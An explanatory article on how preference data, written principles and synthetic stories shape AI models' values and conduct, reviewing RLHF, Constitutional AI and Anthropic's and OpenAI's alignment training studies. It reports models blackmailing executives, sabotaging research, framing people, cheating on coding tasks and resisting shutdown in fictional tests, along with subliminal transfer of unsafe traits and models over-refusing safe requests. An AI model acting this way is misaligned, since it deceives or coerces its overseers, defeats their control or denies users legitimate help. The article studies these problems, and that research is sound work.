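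Researchers used to get these posts easily. Scruples and the datasets of Botzer, Stagkos Efstathiadis, Sabri and their colleagues all drew on Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit. Sabri and Bsher then used 100 automated accounts to fetch the posts from Reddit, because it limited the number of requests per account. This cut the time needed from 33 days to eight hours. In 2023, Reddit ended general access to Pushshift and began charging for heavy use of Reddit data.

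Reddit now sells AI companies access to its users' posts. In 2024 it made agreements with Google, reportedly worth about $60 million a year, and with OpenAI. Under Reddit's user terms, people own what they write but give Reddit a broad licence that it can pass on to others. A company can therefore get permission from Reddit without asking the people who wrote the posts, and they are not paid.

Reddit has also sued companies that it says took posts without a licence. In June 2025 it accused Anthropic of collecting posts for training in breach of the site's terms. That October it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-collection firms, alleging that they had evaded technical barriers to copy Reddit posts from Google's search results. Anthropic and Perplexity disputed the claims.

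Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so these cases depend mainly on its terms of use and on how the companies got the data. Even if courts decide that training on copyrighted text is fair use, a developer could be liable for breaking a website's terms or bypassing its technical barriers.

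## Model answers compared by paid raters

Chatbot developers mainly need judgements of their chatbot's own answers, whereas forum readers judge other people's conduct. Developers therefore pay people, usually called raters, to compare the chatbot's answers. Comparison suits questions with no single right answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder.

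### From a choice to a score

A model writes two answers to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developer trains a reward model on thousands of such picks. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the differences between them predict the picks, usually with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

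Here *r*A and *r*B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the boy who broke his father's camera asks what to do. Answer A, to own up today, scores 2.4, and answer B, to keep quiet, scores 1.4. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will pick A about 73 per cent of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 per cent.

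The loss for each pair is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, and the correction to the scores is almost three times as large for B.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so the reward model can learn that owning up beats keeping quiet without learning whether either answer is acceptable. The gap reflects how many raters prefer A, not how much better they think it is. It should be large if everyone slightly prefers A, but only about 1 if 73 per cent find B disgraceful and the rest prefer it.

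### Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is an early and widely used example. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected it from American workers on Mechanical Turk and freelancers on Upwork, another online marketplace (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). At first, about 20 people produced some 80 per cent of the data. Of 28 regular raters who answered a survey, 19 were white and 20 had a degree. The researchers chose regular raters for the quality and variety of their writing, without checking whether the raters' choices between answers agreed with anyone else's.

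The raters did two separate tasks:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater does | Asks the model for help or advice | Tries to make the model say something harmful |
| Which answer the rater picks | The more helpful and honest | The more harmful |
| Which answer training favours | The one picked | The one not picked |
| Comparisons | About 118,000 | About 44,000 |

Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For helpfulness, raters got brief instructions and a longer page of examples, which warned them not to reward false statements, but they still often preferred answers with broken web links. For harmlessness, they got brief instructions to make the model behave badly, with no definition of harm.

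Anthropic's researchers and the raters agreed on 63 per cent of about 320 pairs. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent, so kappa is about 0.26, far below the 0.54 for the values in *Goofus & Gallant*. However, Bai and colleagues suspected that their pairs were harder than most.

Training on the comparisons nevertheless produced a model whose answers raters preferred to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, and which was much less harmful than one trained only for helpfulness. But the helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, probably because refusals are often labelled the better answer in the harmlessness data and the worse one in the helpfulness data. Among reward models trained on both sets, larger ones were less affected by this conflict.

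The reward model also chose the right answer 86 per cent of the time on a separate test written by researchers. Its most confident mistakes were all about honesty. In the worst, it strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate account of American presidential elections to an admission of not knowing.

### Winning answers that are still harmful

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the winning answers from the harmlessness data. They judged 11.8 per cent acceptable because the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse. Only one person judged each answer, so the exact shares are uncertain.

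Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models on the dataset. One of them, GPT-2, refused 61 per cent of unsafe requests after training on all the data and almost none after training on the helpfulness data alone. But it also refused 34 per cent of safe requests. The word "sorry" appeared in a fifth of its answers, often in apologies for not understanding. The researchers had fine-tuned the models to imitate the winning answers before using the preference pairs, which may have taught the models to copy the failures directly.

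Refusal rates also varied with the group a question mentioned. Among safe questions about discrimination, GPT-2 refused 92 per cent of those mentioning African Americans and 30 per cent of those mentioning young people. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, so a model can learn to associate the names of groups with danger. When the researchers removed prompts containing any of 50 such terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell from 34 to 23 per cent, but another model's rose from 16 to 17 per cent, so these terms explain only part of the problem.

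### Written guidelines and expert criteria

Other developers have told their raters much more. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI screened about 40 contractors in 2022 and gave them detailed instructions. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The higher figure may not be due to the instructions, because Anthropic's 63 per cent measured agreement between raters and researchers, and on different answers. OpenAI also told its contractors which qualities to prioritise, whereas Anthropic had split the question into two tasks. The contractors were to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

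OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave and gives examples of good and bad answers. When OpenAI released the first version in 2024, it said that its data labellers would use the document as a guideline. The 2025 versions rank OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of companies that build on the model, then the user's. A rater who follows this ranking records whether an answer complies with OpenAI's policy, even if the rater would prefer a different answer.

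Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. If a user reports chest pain, for example, the criteria might be +8 for advising an ambulance, +3 for explaining why, and −5 for suggesting a painkiller first. An answer that advises an ambulance without explaining why, and suggests the painkiller first, earns 8 − 5 = 3 of the 11 possible points, or 27 per cent.

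Although HealthBench is a test, a developer can use the same kind of score as a reward in training. Unlike a bare preference, the score shows which part of an answer was wrong, and it can be low for both answers if both are bad. But doctors' time is expensive, and an answer gets no credit for a good point that nobody listed.

### The missing reason

An ordinary preference pair records which answer a rater chose, but not why. The rater may have picked it because it was kinder, more accurate, longer or better laid out. Even so, Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for values, according to *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026).

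When raters give reasons, they seldom mention values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied conversations about values or controversial subjects in PRISM, a preference dataset built for diversity. They used a language model to sort the raters' explanations, each of which could include several reasons. Helpfulness appeared in 55.7 per cent of explanations, factual accuracy in 29.5 per cent and agreement with the rater's values in only 11.4 per cent. Agreement with the rater's values was no more common, at 10.4 per cent, even in the quarter of pairs whose answers differed most in the values they expressed.

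People may care about values without using them to choose between two particular answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports how often certain groups of keywords appeared in comments explaining choices between answers in HelpSteer 2, another preference dataset, and in comments from PRISM's opening survey, which asked people about AI in general.

| Theme | Reasons for a choice | General survey |
|---|---|---|
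| Factual | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safe | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethical | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fair | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Most pairs probably gave raters no occasion to mention fairness, because both answers were equally fair.

Some of the raters' choices may not reflect any settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

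Yao and colleagues asked for the reason directly by having participants rank the values that should guide an answer before giving it. A language model classified 95.3 per cent of the answers as consistent with the ranking. It still classified 84.5 per cent as consistent after the researchers swapped the top two values, so you often can't tell from an answer which value the participant ranked first.

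### Audits of the values in preference data

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted 6,501 items from the Helpful and Harmless dataset into seven groups of values. Seeking information accounted for 37 per cent, wisdom or knowledge for 31 per cent, and justice and the rights of people and animals for 3 per cent. Five annotators who labelled the same 200 items agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85.

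Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on their annotations and applied it to the whole dataset. It put 33.84 per cent of winning answers and 33.71 per cent of losing ones under wisdom, and 1.76 per cent of each under justice. These percentages reflect what people talked about more than which answers raters preferred, because the two sides of a pair contain the same conversation and differ only in the last reply. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, so in longer conversations it may never have reached that reply. The audit shows that the dataset has few examples about justice, but it can't show whether raters favoured the more just answer.

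Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separated these two questions. They first had a program find the ways in which paired answers differ, such as using lists or refusing a request. Then they measured how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. They applied this to seven datasets and found that the labels often conflict:

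- In the Helpful and Harmless data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by the same amount.
- On LMArena, a website where the public compares models, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19.
- Jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in the Helpful and Harmless data.

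Developers often mix such datasets, so models are trained on contradictory examples of when to refuse. Movva and colleagues substituted their own judgement for the public's by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which a refusal had typically lost to an unsafe answer. Training a reward model on the relabelled data raised its score on a safety test from 9 to 46 per cent; random guessing would score 25 per cent. Its other scores hardly changed.

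A feature can make answers lose even when raters don't dislike it. In Community Alignment, another dataset built for diversity, stressing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these labels could wrongly penalise the same emphasis in answers to questions about the environment. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes how to check for this problem by measuring which features raters prefer within each group of related topics.

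Checking the data can't reveal everything a reward model will favour. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models on identical preference data. The reward models still favoured different values, because each had kept some of the leanings of its base model.

### From chat to tools

Raters in these projects mostly compared replies in a conversation. Safety training on similar chat data did not stop Claude 4 models from resorting to blackmail in fictional tests where they could use tools. When Kutasov and colleagues repeated a smaller version of that training on another model, its rate of misconduct in such tests fell only slightly and levelled off early. The chat format can't fully explain this, because they also found that a different set of chats, in which Claude gave users carefully reasoned ethical advice, did improve its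 conduct with tools.

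## Answers written and labelled by models from stated principles

Claude wrote the advice in those chats, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, and human raters didn't write or judge any of it. People still decide what counts as a good answer by writing the principles, which a model applies to each case. A model can use one principle to label a hundred thousand answers. A developer that changes its mind can edit the principle and run the model again instead of paying for new human labels.

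### Constitutional AI

Many of the researchers behind the Helpful and Harmless dataset developed this method later the same year. Their first assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, because raters had rewarded evasive answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted one that would explain its objections instead. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and wrote 16 short principles about harm. The first stage produces answers to imitate:

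1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. Asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers' instructions tell it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles, drawn at random. It replies that the advice invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer, and now advises against the break-in.
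4. It repeats the criticism and rewriting with other principles, for four revisions per prompt.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage produces preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model judges which one better fits a given principle. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. If the boy with the broken camera asked for advice, the feedback model might give a probability of 0.9 to "tell your father today" and 0.1 to "put it back in its case". These probabilities serve as the labels, so they record the feedback model's confidence as well as its choice. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness,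 then used it for reinforcement learning.

They also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This made its probabilities overconfident, close to 0 or 1, so they limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.97 pushes the gap between two answers' scores towards ln(0.97 / 0.03), about 3.5, while a label of 0.6 pushes it towards ln(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.4. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme answers.

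Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison itself favoured the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, while the workers who produced the older labels had no such instruction. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better labelling instructions rather than from having a model do the labelling.

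Too much training made the model harsh or gushing. For example, when asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly said no, then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

The method also used more human judgement than the phrase "without human labels" suggests. The starting model had already been trained on human labels to be helpful, and people wrote the sample critiques that showed it what to do. The researchers chose the principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way.

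### Principles need interpreting

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lists several Claude models among its authors. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank answers. The constitution relies mostly on general principles, with a few fixed bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons.

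*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or are vague, annotators and training algorithms have wide discretion over which answer ranks higher. Models use that discretion differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, and their agreement was only 0.42 (kappa). One answer gave a home-schooling parent a long list of science topics that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent's religious views required. The judges disagreed about whether an answer with no false statements could still break the rule on being factual. A developer that uses only one model as judge will get consistent labels and won't see this disagreement.

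### Correct refusals and reasoned refusals

Kutasov and colleagues tested what model-written answers should contain. They measured how often models misbehaved in three kinds of fictional scenario, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

Researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge model kept only the transcripts in which Claude behaved properly. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts only reduced misconduct to 15 per cent, even though every example showed the correct choice in a situation much like the test.

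The researchers then gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote its answers, and removed the instruction before training. The best version told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The choices in the transcripts were the same as before, but the explanations were fuller. In one transcript written without the instruction, Claude weighs safety against speed and takes one sentence to reject sabotaging a rival system. In another, written with the instruction, Claude explains that altering performance data would be falsification, criticises the unfair measure that made it tempting, and plans to object through proper channels.

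| Training data | Amount | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct choice | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct choice with reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, scaled up | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The researchers also used Anthropic's existing preference model (its term for a reward model) to choose which transcripts to keep. This worked even worse than the judge that checked only for the correct choice. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging proper conduct in these situations. A developer that filtered its training data with such a model would be relying on the same poor judgement it was trying to correct.

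### The advice data

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The current limit dates from an incident in which an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a figure, asks whether anyone has fixed the causes of that incident, and suggests automatic action for small, reversible measures and human approval for anything that could cause a serious outage.

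The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem where the stakes are moderately high.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude improve that message, following guidance from the researchers. They had noticed, for instance, that its imaginary users introduced themselves by name and gave more background than real people do.
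5. Generate an answer, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Give Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

Without step 4, misconduct was 2 per cent, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. Without step 6, in which Claude revised the answers against the text, training on three million tokens of ethical advice left misconduct at 19 per cent, hardly better than no training.

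Kutasov and colleagues think reasons matter more than actions because principles carry over to situations missing from the training data, whereas a demonstration may teach only what to do in one situation. Their published transcripts are consistent with this. Before the training, a model that blackmails an executive reasons that its main goal outweighs the ethical problem. After the training, a model in the same position lists five options, rejects blackmail as manipulation, and accepts its shutdown as a legitimate company decision.

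But step 6 could have changed the tone, detail and accuracy of the answers as well as their reasons. Training on the same rewritten answers with only the reasons deleted would be a firmer test. The result is also hard to explain by the presence of reasons alone, because the answers from step 5 probably contained reasons too. It may instead have depended on how well the reasons fitted the constitution.

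The experiment shows that a model can write better examples than its own conduct would suggest. Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the advice data, had behaved badly in 22 per cent of the tests. It was given the constitution and a chance to revise its answers, and training on those answers nearly eliminated this misconduct.

Training on the test-like scenarios may hide a problem instead of solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on them and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Those models differ in other ways, so a comparison of the training sets is cleaner evidence. The 3 million tokens of advice also gave better results than 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios on a broader set of alignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues also had success training on stories and documents about the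 constitution.

### Training environments with unused tools

The researchers also adapted the plain chats used in safety training. They kept the users' messages, most of which made harmful requests, but added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied background instructions. The tools were useless for the request, and a human user was always present. The model's conduct in the fictional scenarios improved faster during reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these versions than on plain chats alone.

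The paper calls this effect substantial in its introduction and "small but significant" in its results. The experiment also changed the tools and the background instructions together, so it can't show which of them helped. Even so, a developer can make this change to examples it already has with little effort.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI has tested whether rewards based on broad principles have a similarly wide effect. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues defined 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, and treating parties in a way that would still seem fair if they swapped places. A language model combined these traits with 12 subject areas, such as health, law and games, to write realistic conversations in which behaving well takes more than refusing.

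Each conversation has its own scoring criteria. In one conversation, a user is writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. A good answer must clearly withdraw the claim, invent no new citations, separate the evidence on Crohn's from evidence on a related disease, and offer only claims that the user can check.

These conversations made up 5 per cent of the reinforcement learning data. The researchers compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on standard data alone.

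| What the 5 per cent contained | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All subject areas, scored for the traits | 53 on alignment, safety and health | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average across all 53 |
| Health conversations only, scored for beneficial behaviour | 19 outside health | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average across all 19 |
| All subject areas, scored for general helpfulness | 10 of the main tests | No significant improvement |

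When the researchers scored the same conversations for the traits, the model improved significantly on seven of those ten tests. The improvement came from the scoring criteria, since training on the conversations without them had no measurable effect on the model's conduct. Most surprisingly, training only on good medical conversations raised the model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks from 0.14 to 0.40.

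The trained model also refused more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13 to 24 per cent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday chats. To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which neither model refused, and reported an average gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 20 tests. But seven of those tests measure traits that the training rewarded. Without those seven, the average gain in the published figures is about 0.06, and the gains on tests of scheming and deceptive reasoning almost disappear. The improvement is real but smaller than the headline figures, and on some tests it may consist largely of refusals.

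It was also smaller on tests built from real users' conversations, at 3.6 points on average. But the training made the model harder to corrupt. When both models were prompted to give bad medical advice, the trained model's average health score fell from about 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model's fell from 0.40 to 0.14.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these methods rely on a model's judgement, and a model can pass on more than the judgement a developer asked for. Researchers first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. When asked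 to name its favourite animal, the student sometimes picks cats.

The effect extends beyond harmless preferences. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students picked up a teacher's unsafe behaviour from filtered records of its actions. The remaining actions were milder than an ordinary model's, so copying them should have made the students more cautious.

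Training with Anthropic's temporary instructions follows the same steps as the cat experiment: instruct a model, collect its answers, delete the instruction and train on what remains. Unlike in the cat experiment, the answers openly discuss the values in the instruction. Some of the benefit could still have come from patterns that no reader would notice, and the published experiments don't separate their effect from that of the open discussion.

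How much a developer should worry depends on when the transfer happens, and the evidence is mixed:

- It is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). This is a common arrangement. In Constitutional AI, for example, the feedback model was typically a pretrained model of the kind the assistant had started from.
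- Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers when its system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 13 per cent when the researchers removed it, compared with 9 per cent before training. However, transfer was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI hasn't disclosed.
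- Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect in earlier experiments, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recounts. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, made up random lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number, and these still passed on much of the preference.

A model that only labels answers can also transmit a trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) had a neutral student model write number lists and a judge model that favoured a particular animal choose between them. Training on the judge's choices made the student favour that animal more, and training on the reversed choices made it favour the animal less. The researchers had selected the lists on which the judge's preference for the animal made the most difference,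 which ordinary labelling wouldn't do.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that advantage by using the judge's full score as the reward. They detected transfer in 17 of 48 settings, but it was slight. A typical shift changed the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. They detected no transfer with judges from a different family of models. But when they replaced the judges that favoured an animal with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies appeared in the student's answers.

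### How far human checks correct for this

Reading the data can reveal visible faults, such as a preachy tone or a badly argued refusal, but not a preference for cats hidden in a list of numbers. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, note that none of the filters tested in earlier work reliably removed or detected such a bias, even when the person checking knew what to look for. Their own program compares the data with clean answers and names the likely topic of the bias. Its correlation with the correct topic was 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't. A developer that generates its own data knows which model wrote it, so it is in the better position.

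Human labels can also correct bias in a model's labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) does this statistically, using a small set of human preferences and a larger set from a model. This gave better results than simply mixing the two sets. The method needs people who have a view on the answers, so it is better suited to a model that judges insults too leniently than to one with a hidden bias towards certain numbers.

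Developers have to make the correction separately for each model. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models as annotators on six tasks and found that some avoided labelling text as harmful while others applied that label too readily. A developer that switched to a newer judge without taking a new human sample could keep correcting for the old judge's errors and miss the new judge's errors.

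People can also test the finished model, which can reveal a bad trait regardless of how the model acquired it. Crowd workers made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the models in the Constitutional AI study. But tests can't rule out harmful conduct in situations they don't include, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge about their own.

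## Stories and documents about how AI systems behave

Besides conversations, developers have models write stories, news articles and reports about AI systems that behave well. They hope that training a model on these documents, before it learns to act as an AI, will change its predictions about how AIs behave.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", a pretrained model is likely to portray an assistant that behaves like the AIs in books, films and articles, which often lie, seize power or resist shutdown. Researchers call bad behavior that arises this way self-fulfilling misalignment.

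If the hypothesis is right, fiction about hostile AI gives models bad examples to learn from, even when the AI's behaviour is clearly labelled as wrong. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of its crew, which is plainly presented as bad, but a model trained on the story would still learn that this is what AIs do. For the same reason, a story about an admirable AI could work as a good example even if nobody in it praises the AI.

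Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes early evidence that texts about AI systems can influence how a model behaves. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. During its training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because its training data included the transcripts.

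Kutasov and colleagues found another sign when they changed the AI's name in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse under other names than as Claude. They think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and that a different name makes it less likely to stay in the character that safety training gave it.

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, told the publication Transformer that the problem is still "pretty hypothetical", although he thinks the mechanism is probably real. Models may also resemble fictional AIs because the writers predicted AI behaviour correctly. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a capable system might arrive at the idea without reading about it. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change what a model reads about AI while keeping everything else the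 same.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The first model's training data was ordinary web text. The second model's was the same text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the total. For the other two, they added about 1 per cent of synthetic documents to the ordinary text, using documents that showed AIs behaving badly for one model and documents that showed AIs behaving well for the other.

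The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad option is always one that would help an AI pursue any of many different goals.

For each of 2,671 of these questions, the researchers built about 2,800 good documents and as many bad ones. Training on the good documents therefore exposed a model to thousands of accounts of an AI making the right choice in each situation. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The figures after post-training were measured with a prompt that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

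| What the model read about AI | Questions with documents, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Questions with documents, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered text | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Ordinary text and bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Ordinary text and good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The good examples made a large difference, which carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after post-training. Adding them also worked better than filtering out documents about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because the good documents often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on almost no text about AI has no examples of that choice to learn from.

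The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear. The model that read them throughout training chose more or less at random, since guessing would give 50 per cent bad choices. After post-training it did better than the model that had read only ordinary text. But when the researchers added the bad documents only in midtraining, or just after it, the share of bad choices rose to 67 and 74 per cent respectively, and it was still above 40 per cent after post-training. They think that reading about bad conduct early in training may make it easier for post-training to remove, but they have no firm explanation.

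The good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49 to 45 per cent after post-training, with drops of 11 points each in elementary science and physical common sense. Adding the documents later reduced the average only to 47 per cent. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The test is a larger reason for doubt, because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task with tools, which models of this size can't manage. The textbook questions are new to the model, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in the same format as the others and on the same kinds of risk. A reader of Tice and colleagues' post announcing the results guessed that much of the effect comes from how closely the documents resemble the questions. The personality tests that Tice and colleagues ran fit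 this guess, since the good documents barely changed the models' scores on broad traits such as agreeableness.

### Long stories about good characters

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction unrelated to the test questions. One collection had 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a good AI, so that Huckleberry Finn, for instance, travels with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about invented benevolent beings, whose name was a special token that appears nowhere else. The researchers then told the model that it was one of these beings.

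Neither collection did nearly as well as the documents built from the questions. The model that played a benevolent being made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text, but it had also trained on filtered text, which reduces bad choices by itself.

Length may be part of the reason. Based on the published totals, the average is about 740 tokens for a question-based document, 12,000 for a story about the beings and 169,000 for a rewritten book. Most of a long story is scenery, plot and other characters, so only a small share of the training tokens describes the good character's choices. The stories also rarely involved the high-stakes situations in the test, and a model this small may not be able to connect the stories to those situations.

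Hyperstition, a project that uses language models to write fiction about good AIs, produced the stories about the benevolent beings. Its organisers have since become more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give a model a character. Blunt, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good seemed to work better than stories that show them being good. The organisers also doubt that a developer should tell a model in public use that it is an angelic being, because it isn't one.

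### Anthropic's stories

Anthropic had more success with fiction. In the first test, Kutasov and colleagues had a pretrained model write stories by prompting it with Claude's constitution, then a note that Claude had written a story about a superintelligent AI that embodies the constitution, and then a title. They trained another pretrained model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on general chat transcripts. It behaved significantly better in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios than a model trained only on the chat transcripts, although the stories were not written about such scenarios.

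They then made about 12,000 more stories, averaging some 2,500 tokens each. In these, the AI shows what they call good "mental health". It sets boundaries, deals with its own self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, many of them quite ordinary. The narration describes what happens in the character's mind. This invented passage is in a similar style:

> The clinic would switch Tern off on Friday. Tern noticed that it was already listing reasons for a delay, and that most of them were about Tern. It deleted the list and wrote to the manager that, from Monday, somebody else would need to order the vaccines.

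The second sentence contains the label. A transcript of Tern's message would show an AI accepting shutdown, but it wouldn't show the temptation the AI had rejected or its reasons for rejecting it.

Adding the 12,000 stories to a set of other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Another mixture, of more than 300 million tokens, reduced it from over 60 to 25 per cent, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added more data.

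Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter. The psychological detail may be important, or any story about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. They don't report a comparison with the same amount of fiction on other subjects, which would show how much of the improvement depends on the AI's conduct.

### Why documents taught the constitution better than chat

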